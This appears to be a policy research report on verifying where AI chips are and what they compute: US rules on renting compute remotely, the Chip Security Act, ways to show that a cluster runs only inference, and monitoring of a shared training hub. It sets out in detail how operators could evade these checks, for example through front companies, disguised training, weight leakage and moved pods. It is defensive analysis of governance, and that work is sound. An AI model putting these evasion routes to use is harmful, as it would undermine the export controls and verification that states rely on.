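Renting has this advantage only if the law covers it, and until November 2026 American law mostly did not. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import an accelerator could therefore rent one in Malaysia, and the chip would still pass every location check.

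In response, two members of Congress proposed the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy" (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026).

The November rule goes much further, requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs.

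"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 7.6% of the Johor cluster if it uses that chip. At half their maximum speed, 760 H100s could perform about 1.2×10^25 operations in a year. That is roughly a fortieth of the compute used in the largest training runs of late 2025, but 12 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The threshold therefore stops a Chinese company from training a leading model in one rented facility but still allows substantial work there.

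The rule covers some obvious ways around the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that it adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, those that share resources and workloads as one system. If the Johor operator starts with Malaysian customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese one, that change also needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. The rule also applies to chips built into foreign-made servers. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

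To comply, the Johor operator has to find out who its customers are, who ultimately owns them, whether they are renting for somebody else, and how much computing power they use in total. Knowing where the chips are doesn't answer these questions, but it does identify which operator has to answer them. The obvious danger is a customer that is a front company with a convincing Singaporean owner. Huawei allegedly used front companies to buy more than 2 million chips from TSMC, which suggests that customer checks can fail at a very large scale. A Chinese customer could also use several unconnected providers, each just below the threshold. The providers would presumably need no licence unless joining them for one training run made them "linked".

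The rule does not distinguish between training and inference. BIS wants to limit computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models, so a promise to run inference only would not exempt the Johor operator. But the rule does exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on social media. A customer could rent 5,000 chips for a recommender and use them to train a language model. The location and ownership checks would not reveal this, so the operator would need evidence of what the chips compute to notice it.

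The rule could also still change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable.

### The Chip Security Act

Licences and customer checks rely on the owner's report of where the chips are. The Chip Security Act would require evidence of their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip had been illegally diverted.

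The committee's definition is broad. As Rehman explains, it covers physical measures and security features in software, firmware or hardware, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. Options include location checks by ping and periodic on-site audits or inventories. The original May 2025 version of the bill also required exporters to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. That duty would be useful even without new technology, because a seller often hears about a problem before the government does.

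The case for the act is that it would legally require location evidence. Nvidia already requires foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its tracking tool, but that policy is voluntary on Nvidia's part, could be reversed, and doesn't bind other chipmakers. A law would bind them all, and it would give BIS evidence to compare with the declarations in a licence application.

The chip industry doubts that tracking will work at scale, and some foreign buyers fear surveillance or remote shutdown. Rehman, who supports stricter checks, says the deadlines are too long and attributes them mainly to industry pressure. The text also requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. That wording protects companies from impossible demands, but a cautious department could use it to justify requiring very little. A yearly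 audit and an hourly ping might both satisfy the definition, although their chances of detecting missing chips would differ greatly.

The act would also leave a gap for older hardware. If the president signed it in December 2026, the requirement might not begin until December 2027, and chips already in Johor by then would apparently be exempt until they moved or changed hands. Because the act addresses diversion, it would not show who rents the chips or what they compute. This is a weakness only if Congress treats the act as a substitute for the remote-access rule.

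The act is now close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip export bills for the annual defence bill on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The negotiated defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for a final vote (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that members of both parties support the export controls and that Congress was on course to pass them within days. The final wording may differ from the committee's.

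### What each deal checks and what it takes on trust

None of the published terms includes a technical check that would distinguish training from inference. The VEU guidelines came closest, but they relied on the operator's own logs.

| Arrangement | What somebody checks | What the verifier takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for Malaysia or its neighbours | The buyer, destination and declared use, before shipment | That the chips stay there and the use doesn't change |
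| American-owned data centre in the same countries | Reports from the companies that ship or transfer the chips | That the chips stay after delivery and the reports are accurate |
| VEU guidelines of January 2025, never enforced and now repealed | Ownership, site security, and chip counts twice a year | That the counts are honest between audits, and that training stays within the limit |
| Gulf partnerships | Security and reporting, on terms that are mostly unpublished | For outsiders, almost everything, including whether the checks take place |
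| H200 sales to China | The chips' performance, the quantity sold and the buyer's screening procedures | Who uses the chips inside China, and for what |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Customers' ownership and how much computing power they rent | That customers are not fronts, and that exempt recommender systems are what they seem |
| Chip Security Act, if passed in its committee form | Whether chips have been diverted, by a method still to be chosen | Who rents the chips, and what they compute |

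## How could an operator show that a cluster only runs inference?

None of the American terms for chips hosted abroad includes a technical test to distinguish training from inference, so the operator of the hypothetical Johor cluster would have to offer one. The operator could limit the data that passes between pods, record the traffic so the verifier can check samples later, or let the verifier measure the chips' power supply.

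### One chip, two jobs

Training and inference share much of their arithmetic. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) divide a training step into a forward pass, which inference also needs; a backward pass, which calculates corrections to the weights; and an optimiser update, which applies them. A chip that can do the forward pass can usually do the rest, because the backward pass is mostly the same kind of multiplication.

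Chipmakers could try to design accelerators that are useless for training. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take at least two years and might be impossible, since developers could invent training methods to suit the new chips. For now, the evidence has to come from how the operator connects and uses ordinary chips.

The most useful difference between training and inference is in how pods communicate. To train one large model on thousands of chips, developers commonly give each pod a copy of the model and a different share of the examples. After each step, every pod has its own proposed corrections, called gradients, with one number for each weight. The pods have to average these gradients before they continue, or their copies of the model drift apart. When the same pods answer customers' questions, each can work alone, receiving and sending only text.

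### What counts as inference

A cluster is inference-only over a stated period if every AI job on its listed chips runs a model whose weights were already fixed, and nothing computed there changes any model's weights beyond an agreed allowance, which can be zero. A promise not to train "at scale" needs a numerical limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites MIRI's draft treaty, which sets limits of 10^24 operations for training a new model and 10^23 for fine-tuning an existing one.

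| Activity on the cluster | Do weights change there? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers with a finished model | No | Inference |
| Testing a finished model | No | Inference |
| Fine-tuning, including methods that train only a small add-on to the model | Yes | Training |
| Reinforcement learning, with all its stages on the cluster | Yes | Training |
| Reinforcement learning, with the weight updates made elsewhere | No | Inference, although it is part of a training run |
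| Writing text from which another model will learn | No | Inference, although it supplies a training run |

Reinforcement learning complicates an inference-only promise because it combines inference and training. A model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and a program scores the attempts. The developer then trains the model by changing its weights so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. If the Johor cluster generated the attempts and a data centre in another country changed the weights, the Johor operator would be keeping its promise while doing much of the work of a training run.

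A definition that forbids any output meant for training would close that gap, but the operator often can't know how a customer will use a page of text, and no instrument in the building could measure that. It seems better to keep a definition that somebody can check, and to write any limit on purposes as a separate promise with its own evidence.

### The calculation behind a one-megabit cap

An interconnect limit would make use of the difference in communication. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart worked through an example with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights, running in pods of 128 H100 chips. Each gradient takes up 2 bytes, and one training step takes 6.2 seconds:

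405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB per step

810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

For inference, the data consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. In Meta's tests, 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens per second, which suggests 40,000 for a pod of 128:

40,000 × 17 bits / 8 ≈ 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s

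Writing is slower than reading and would need only about 17 KB/s. Ordinary training therefore moves roughly 1.5 million times as much data between pods as inference does.

A developer who wanted to train over slow links would use distributed training, in which each pod works alone for many steps before sharing the overall change to its copy of the model. Developers can also compress what the pods send. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 100-fold saving from each technique, or 10,000-fold in total, which lowers the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB/s. They suggested a cap of 125 KB/s (1 megabit per second) in each direction, which is a little more than inference needs and about 1/105 of what distributed training needs. Under that cap, a pod would compute for about 10 minutes and then take 18 hours to exchange 8.1 GB.

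Another way to divide the work is to put different layers of the model in different pods, which pass on intermediate results for each token. This moves much less data than exchanging gradients, but Scher and Thiergart estimated that pods under the cap could still process only 1,250 tokens per second with 100-fold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's own training.

The margin is much smaller for inference. Text uses 85 of the permitted 125 KB/s, and a one-megabyte picture would use a pod's whole allowance for eight seconds. Scher and Thiergart had no good answer for images and video, but they suggested limiting most pods to text and adding oversight for the others.

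To enforce the cap, they proposed network equipment with a physical switch between slow and fast modes, which inspectors and cameras could see. They also considered metal enclosures around the pods to block hidden radio links, because a link of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for distributed training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a version built into the chips, which would exchange data only with chips they had verified as authorised. This would reduce reliance on cameras but complicate repairs, because a replacement chip would need permission to join its pod. A few compromised devices could also relay data between pods.

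### Seventy-five days to load a model

Before a pod can answer any questions, it has to load the model. Under the cap, that would take

810 GB / 125 KB/s ≈ 6.5 million seconds, or 75 days

Scher and Thiergart propose opening the fast link occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, a common speed inside data centres, the whole model would load in about 16 seconds.

Gradients could go through the same opening. A pod that exchanged them only every 48 hours would take about 28,000 training steps between exchanges. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps, and the one that worked well at that interval used a model with only 150 million weights. So the opening probably wouldn't make a large training run workable today, but it is an obvious weak point. The verifier could reduce the risk by letting the fast link carry data only inwards, since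 pods that train together must also send data. It could also check that the incoming file is the declared model. Scher and Thiergart left such details to later work.

### Training over slow links since 2024

Distributed training has improved since that calculation. Rahman reports that the developers of Covenant-72B, a model with about 73 billion weights, compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, compared with the 100-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. Combined with 500 steps between exchanges, this would give a 73,000-fold saving and reduce the required bandwidth to about 1.8 MB/s. The cap would then slow training by a factor of about 14 instead of 105. Nobody has shown that 500 steps work with a model of this size, so 14 is a pessimistic figure for the verifier. Still, the improvement suggests that a treaty should not fix the cap permanently.

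A 14-fold slowdown would still be a serious obstacle, because the 10,000 chips in Johor would train a model only about as fast as 700 chips normally would. In Rahman's simulations, the hardware needed to reach 10^25 operations costs about $31 million with links of 100 megabits per second and $2.8 billion with links of 10. The suggested cap is lower still, at 1 megabit per second. However, each simulated site had at most the computing power of 16 H100s, so the penalty for pods of 128 would probably be smaller.

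Rahman nevertheless rates bandwidth caps as a weak countermeasure, because the owner of a hidden site can buy a faster internet connection. That is a good objection to relying on caps to stop secret training, but it is weaker for a declared data centre where inspectors can look at the cables.

A more basic limitation is that a pod can train without communicating with any other pod. At half their maximum speed, 128 H100s perform about 2×10^24 operations in a year. At that rate, one pod could pass MIRI's limit for fine-tuning in 18 days and its limit for new models in six months, but would need about 250 years to match the largest training runs of late 2025. The cap is therefore good evidence against training at the largest scale but almost no evidence against fine-tuning.

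Newer hardware makes this worse if the rule counts chips. By Rahman's figures, one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 accelerators has more computing power than 128 H100s. The rule should limit a pod's computing power instead.

### Serving one model from many racks

Inference can also need fast links between many chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that about ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, but inference might run more efficiently on around 128. Larger models may need several racks. Operators may also use some machines to process prompts and others to generate answers, which means moving the model's cache between them. The cache holds intermediate results for all the text so far and is far larger than the text.

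Llama 3.1's cache takes up about half a megabyte per token, because each of the model's 126 layers stores 2,048 two-byte numbers for every token. The cache for a document of 100,000 tokens would be about 52 GB and would take nearly five days to transfer under the cap. An honest operator would therefore have to keep each conversation within one pod or redesign the service.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, Cankaya suggests monitored pods of a few hundred accelerators, which would keep both the model and its caches inside. That looks more realistic for current services, but a larger pod can also do more training. A pod of 512 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in 45 days.

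Demand for fast links could also fall. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the largest models have historically needed tightly connected clusters for inference, but that newer designs use only part of the model for each query and so move less data. Some networks already split a single request among machines in different places. A cap that suits one model could be wasteful or unworkable for the next, so the operator and verifier would probably have to renegotiate it whenever the operator changed models.

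### Recording the traffic and re-running samples

Another option is to leave the links fast and make the operator account for what passed through them. A cryptographic commitment makes this possible without showing the verifier any customer's questions. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a recorder for all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Together with the checks in Cankaya's draft, it would work as follows:

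1. A recording device on the cables computes a hash of each batch of data that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The device sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of that message, so the operator can confirm that nothing else has leaked.
3. The operator stores the data, along with a log of the model and settings that produced each answer.
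4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a sealed computer system.
5. That system checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared model on the recorded question, and compares the result with the recorded answer.
6. Only the verdict leaves the system.

An operator that secretly trained a model would eventually want to use it. Sending the weights out of the cluster would create traffic that doesn't match any declared question and answer. Using the new model inside the cluster would produce answers that the declared model does not reproduce.

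The sampling works in the same way as spot checks on chips. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

The total number of records makes no difference, which helps a service that handles millions of requests a day. But an operator would need to send a secret model out only once, so its weights could make up far less than 0.1% of the traffic. The verifier should therefore also check the largest transfers and anything logged as something other than questions and answers.

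Inference does not always give the same answer twice, because tiny rounding differences can change which word the model picks. The check has to tolerate some mismatches, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 0.1 bits per token could leak this way. In their worst case, 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, the 10,000 Johor chips could leak 2 megabits per second and would take about 37 days to send out the 810 GB of Llama 3.1. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable would shrink the leak. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software in 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed.

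A recorder at the edge of the building also does not capture work that stays inside. To detect such work, the verifier would have to compare the computing time the declared inference needs with the time available. In the earlier example, the verifier could lose track of 1 million chip-hours a year, which is only 1.1% of what the Johor cluster supplies. Demand rises and falls during the day, so an honest operator will often have far more than 1.1% of its chips idle. Cankaya suggests making the operator fill unused memory with random data and then asking for pieces of it at short notice, which would leave no room for a hidden job.

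Most of this exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,000 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that filters traffic at full speed, so the gap may not be hard to close. The team expects a few engineers to need several months to build a demonstration device. But the scheme depends on guards and inspectors making sure that no unrecorded cable or radio link leaves the building.

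### What the power supply reveals

Power measurements have had more laboratory testing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings with 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use during the optimiser update, when the chip rewrites the weights.

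They then tried to disguise training as inference. After the software had learned from other disguises, it detected three of the four methods at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixes small weight updates into genuine inference, only 48–88% of the time, but adding a test for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200 doing permitted work and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching software to recognise training. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

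One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the observed rate held, 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to wait for repeated or simultaneous alarms before sending anyone to look. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and did not test the monitor against an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool it.

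The method depends heavily on a reference recording that contains only inference. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every sample of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would need to know exactly what the chips were running during the recording, which might require temporary access to the operator's code.

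A single power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than 10,000 sensors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of a large training run, in which thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange data, about once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of the recordings, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small tests, training an equally good model with that disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing.

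These results come from simulated power data, in which one job used 90% of the power for AI work. They are encouraging for detecting a cluster that has mostly switched to training, but they provide little evidence about detecting training on just one of the 78 or so pods in Johor, which the cap would miss. To detect that, the verifier needs sensors on individual racks or chips.

### Which chips are behind the cap?

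A cap, recorder or power sensor provides evidence only about the chips connected to it. Suppose all 78 pods in Johor pass every test in January, and in February the operator moves ten of them to another building. The recorder would show less traffic, as it would in a quiet month. The operator could then use the 1,280 moved chips together for training over fast links. The remaining pods would still pass their tests, and the inference-only evidence from Johor would still be accurate for those pods.

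Location assurance links each chip to a monitored pod. Inspectors' records, seals and cameras can show that the chip is still in its pod, but timed replies are far too imprecise to do so.

Memory checks might eventually do better. According to Cankaya, a server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. A timing device beside the pod could in principle detect this difference, applying delay-based verification at the scale of a rack. Cankaya knows of no demonstration so far.

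Location checks also address distributed training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* expects better distributed training to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens location checks. A chip has a physical location, however little data it exchanges. Rahman argues that if most of the world's AI chips reported their locations, inspectors could find the scattered sites, and a large group of chips that stopped reporting would be a warning sign. This approach requires a nearly complete list of chips.

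### When the inference is AI research

Even perfect evidence that the cluster only runs inference might not reassure the American authority. A cap with inspections and sampling works fairly well if the authority's concern is that a rival will train a leading model on the Johor chips. But if it worries about anything that speeds up the rival's AI development, a promise to run only inference doesn't cover a growing share of what concerns it.

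Training data are one example. In Meta's tests, 16 H100s generated about 1,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the Johor cluster could generate 54 billion tokens a day, or 10 trillion in about six months. Rahman puts the data needed for the largest runs at tens of trillions of tokens, so the cluster could supply a substantial part of the data for one. The text would fit easily within the cap. Scher and Thiergart warned that caps might do little to slow training if most of its cost shifted to generating data.

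AI agents that do research are another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference systems. The researchers who used the agents most ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

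The figures cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they probably overstate the share of all research that agents could do. But each of these agents is a finished model producing text, so it would pass every test on an inference-only cluster. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, the Johor cluster could run about 12,500 at once.

The promise would arguably still be useful, because AI research needs experiments and many of them involve training. Agents in Johor could write code and analyse results, but the training would have to run on other chips, which might be scarce or subject to their own controls. How much protection this gives depends on whether the rival is held back by a lack of ideas and code or by a lack of computing power for experiments. If it lacks ideas and code, inference-only hosting could help it a great deal.

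Ansari also doubts that the line between training and inference will remain a reliable boundary for regulation, as models gain more ability from extra computing at the time of use and the two kinds of work become more alike. The parties could add a promise about what the cluster will be used for. Cankaya's sealed system could in principle check sampled requests against lists of approved models and forbidden uses, and reveal only the result. This check would still need a rule that separates AI research from ordinary programming, and many requests would fit both.

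It would be simpler to limit who can rent the chips and how much computing power each customer gets. The American remote-access rule already does this for customers with headquarters in China, but its threshold of about 760 H100s in one data centre would still be enough to run roughly 950 agents.

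## How would several states monitor one training hub?

A verifier at the Johor cluster looks for any sign of training. Everybody expects training at a hub, so the states have to check that it follows the agreed rules, and do so without learning how a rival builds its models. The difficulty depends first on who owns and controls the site.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, state A trains models in its own domestic data centre and lets its rival, state B, install equipment and send inspectors. The second design puts the site in a neutral state. In the hypothetical hub with 100,000 chips, for example, each rival supplies half the chips, and an institution that neither rival controls runs the building. In the third design, several states jointly own a site and train shared models there.

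| | National site opened to rivals | Site in a neutral state | Jointly owned site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Companies of the home state | Each rival's companies, for their own share | The shared project |
| Who runs the jobs | The same companies | The neutral institution, on each rival's instructions | The project's own staff |
| Who holds the weights | The same companies | The rival that trained the model, within agreed limits | The project, under its members' rules |
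| Who can stop work | The home state; rivals can only complain or leave the agreement | Either rival, by withholding an approval; the host, by cutting the power | The members, by vote or veto; the host, by cutting the power |

These entries describe typical cases, and states could mix them, for example by putting a jointly owned site in a neutral country.

Most published proposals for shared development describe the third design, with friendly members. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", meaning capable states other than the United States and China, build leading models together. Its main argument is that no one of these states could keep paying for this alone. It projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and the cluster for it $20.6 billion. The European Union plans five "gigafactories"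 with at least 100,000 AI chips each, so each would be about as large as the hypothetical hub.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project at heavily secured facilities, with agreements with adversaries coming only in the last of five phases. Neither proposal therefore solves the problem of two rivals in one building, and their advice on location weighs against a neutral hub. Abecassis and colleagues advise their partnership to use as little computing power as possible in non-member states or under foreign ownership, because renting it creates a dependence that grows over time. Both rivals would have to accept that dependence to use a neutral hub.

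### Where to put the site

Harack and colleagues explain why rivals might accept this arrangement. A state trusts hardware on its own territory more than hardware elsewhere because it can watch who goes in and what signals come out. If the site is in state A, only A has this reassurance. State B's data are easier to steal there, and A could more easily tamper with B's checks.

The two losses may be unequal. If A has to show that a secret military model obeys fairly ordinary rules, A has much more to lose from a leak than B, and a site in A might be fair. But B's tests may also be expensive and secret, and then both sides have a strong reason to object to a site in the other's territory. Harack and colleagues conclude that a neutral state is probably one of the best options for a site that checks compliance. They would also have the two rivals control the site jointly, so that in normal operation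 nothing enters or leaves unless both agree.

They also suggest that each rival might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory if somebody attacks the site. That seems sensible for a small checking facility, which holds only copies. At a training hub, it would let one rival destroy three months of another's work by declaring an emergency, so the rivals would probably want each to be able to wipe only its own machines.

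Harack and colleagues see further advantages in using a neutral site for training as well as checking. The checking computers can stand beside the training computers, so sensitive files never have to leave the site. Fewer, larger sites are cheaper to monitor. Rivals could also move chips there gradually and in step, as each gained confidence in the other. Spreading the sites over several neutral countries would stop any one host from threatening a shutdown to win concessions.

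### Checking secret records in a neutral data centre

If A trains at home, B needs a way to check the work without seeing it. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme with two data centres. One belongs to A, the prover, and the other is a neutral site whose hardware and software both states have verified.

1. Inspectors from A and B examine both data centres and install sensors that would reveal later tampering.
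2. While A's data centre works, it produces cryptographic commitments to its code, inputs and outputs. B receives these short codes and nothing else.
3. Later, A sends the underlying data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. The computers there calculate the codes again and compare them with the ones B already holds. If they match, A has supplied the true records.
4. B supplies tests, parts of which it can hide from A. The neutral computers run the tests on A's data.
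5. Both states see the result, such as a pass or a fail, and the neutral data centre deletes A's data.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. Recent Nvidia chips can already produce them with their confidential computing features, though these features are weak against physical attacks. The other way is to put recording devices, like those proposed for inference-only clusters, on the network cables. A hub could run both systems in parallel, so that a cheater would have to defeat two mechanisms that rely on different hardware.

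B's tests also pose a risk to A, because a malicious test could copy A's secrets into the result. The two states would therefore review each other's code before it ran, and could run tests of their own on any hidden parts. A one-bit result also leaves very little room for stolen data.

Some questions may need a person's judgement. Harack and colleagues would let human assessors look at agreed parts of the data and report one bit per judgement. Unlike a computer's memory, the assessors' memories can't be erased, so in extreme cases they might have to live and work in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations.

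In principle, A could replace the neutral building with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation followed the rules without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a system that does this for fine-tuning with a small add-on, on models of 3 billion to 13 billion weights. Proving one training step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one accelerator, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a three-month run would keep the same hardware busy for about 250 years. Proving ten steps out of a million would add only 1% to the run's computing time, but would expose only very widespread cheating. Cankaya, whose draft design for MIRI also relies on sealed evaluation rooms, keeps such proofs as a backup in case they come to need less computing.

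### One training run, from delivery to release

At the neutral hub, both halves of the Oxford scheme can be in one building. Suppose A wants to train a model on its 50,000 chips, and the rivals have agreed that no run may exceed 2×10^26 operations. If the chips are H100s at half their maximum speed, a run of that size takes

2×10^26 / (50,000 × 5×10^14) = 8×10^6 seconds

or 93 days. With 8 seconds per training step, the run has a million steps.

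When the chips arrive, inspectors from both sides match serial numbers with the supplier's records and note where each chip sits and which cables reach it. They can't see inside the chips. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. The inspectors could take apart a random sample of 300, the same number as in the search for missing chips at Johor, but that would destroy about $9 million worth of hardware. They would also have to recognise any alteration, and nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical.

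Cankaya proposes trusting no processor from the other side, even after inspection. B relies on simple recording devices that B made, and A checks everything those devices send out. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar exchange for physical protection, with each bloc building the tamper-resistant casings for the other's chips. Each bloc then has a good reason to make casings that the other can't open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this exchange to the processor that enforces the rules, because a hidden flaw might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

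Next the institution seals the site's network boundary, so that no data can cross it unnoticed. The strictest version is an air gap, meaning no connection to the outside. Couriers bring in encrypted files, and other couriers bring the keys. This is practical because 20 trillion tokens of training text, at 17 bits per token, take up about 43 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. Sensors check for radio and sound signals that might carry data through the walls. The sensors are a risk too, because power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a working chip. Cankaya would therefore let the boundary sensors send B only an alarm.

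An air gap suits training on a fixed collection of text much better than it suits training agents, which may need to practise with websites and other outside tools. Harack and colleagues warn that such tools give a model a way to move data in and out, which may create verification problems nobody can solve. The rivals could build imitation websites inside the hub, which would be less realistic than the real ones, or allow a recorded outside connection and accept a weaker guarantee. Having to choose between these is a serious limitation for a hub meant to train the most capable models.

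A then declares the run. Its training plan contains the data, the algorithms and the settings, including the starting weights. B sees only a commitment to the plan and the few facts the agreement makes public, such as the planned number of operations. If A changes the plan afterwards, it will no longer match the commitment.

During the run, A commits to its records. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to do this at every step with three short codes. The first covers the weights and lets a verifier match any saved copy of the model to a point in the run. The second covers the training data and lets the verifier check any fragment of it. The third covers the optimiser state, the information that the training program carries from one step to the next, and shows that each step began where the last one ended. Storing full copies instead of codes would make the record far too large. For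 a model the size of Llama 3.1, a million copies of the weights alone would fill about 800,000 terabytes.

Scher and Thiergart would test the records by re-running a small part of the training in a data centre that both sides trust and checking that it produces the expected weights. In 2024 they estimated that such a facility was one to six years away. How well the test works depends heavily on how often A saves a full copy of the model, because a re-run has to start from one.

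Suppose A saves a copy every 1,000 steps, which divides the run into 1,000 segments, and secretly uses the chips for something else during ten of them. That would give A 2×10^24 operations, twice the limit for a new model in MIRI's draft treaty. To have a 95% chance of catching this, B would have to re-run about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the run. If A saves a copy every 100 steps, the same amount of cheating takes up 100 of 10,000 segments. For the same chance of catching A, B then needs to re-run only about 300 segments, or 3% of the run, which 2,000 chips could finish in 69 days. Saving copies this often would take about 8,100 terabytes of storage for the weights, and more for the optimiser state.

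These figures assume that the re-run gives exactly the same numbers. The rounding differences that complicate checks on inference can grow over many training steps, so B would again have to tolerate some mismatch. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it may be impossible to know that the record A presents is the only one that could have led to the final weights. Commitments made during the run help, since A would have to invent the false record in real time.

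B also tests the finished model in the sealed room, for example for the ability to help design weapons. The rivals then have three main choices for the weights. A can take them home, but then the hub loses all control and A can fine-tune the model as it likes. The weights can stay at the hub, where the model is run to answer questions. Or the hub can delete them if the model fails its tests. Harack and colleagues also describe hardware that encrypts weights with agreed keys as they leave the hub. If A and B each held one of two keys, neither could read an exported copy alone. This is difficult because the hardware has to tell weights apart from ordinary answers, which must pass through unencrypted.

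### What needs a location and what needs a guard

Timed replies from distant servers are of little use at a hub, because the inspectors already know where the building is. They need to know where each chip is inside it. Physical access matters more at a hub than at any other site considered so far.

According to Cankaya, guards and sensors must continuously watch who enters, which devices those people touch, the cables to the recording devices, stray radio and sound signals, and the outer perimeter. They must also watch repairs, which a hub with 100,000 chips would need almost every day even at the low replacement rate of 0.45% a year. Inspectors can visit at random intervals to examine seals, test the sensors and confirm who made each device.

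| Step | What location assurance adds | What continuous physical access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Checking hardware on arrival | A record of each chip's rack | Supervision of deliveries and repairs |
| Sealing the network boundary | Proof that the listed chips are inside it | Nearly everything: guards, cameras and signal sensors |
| Declaring the run | Proof that the declared chips exist | Nothing |
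| Committing to records | Proof that no listed chip works out of the recorders' reach | Protection of the recorders and their cables |
| Testing the records and model | Proof that the checking computers are the ones both sides examined | Protection of the sealed room |
| Deciding where the weights go | Very little, because a file can be in many places | Searches of everyone and everything that leaves |

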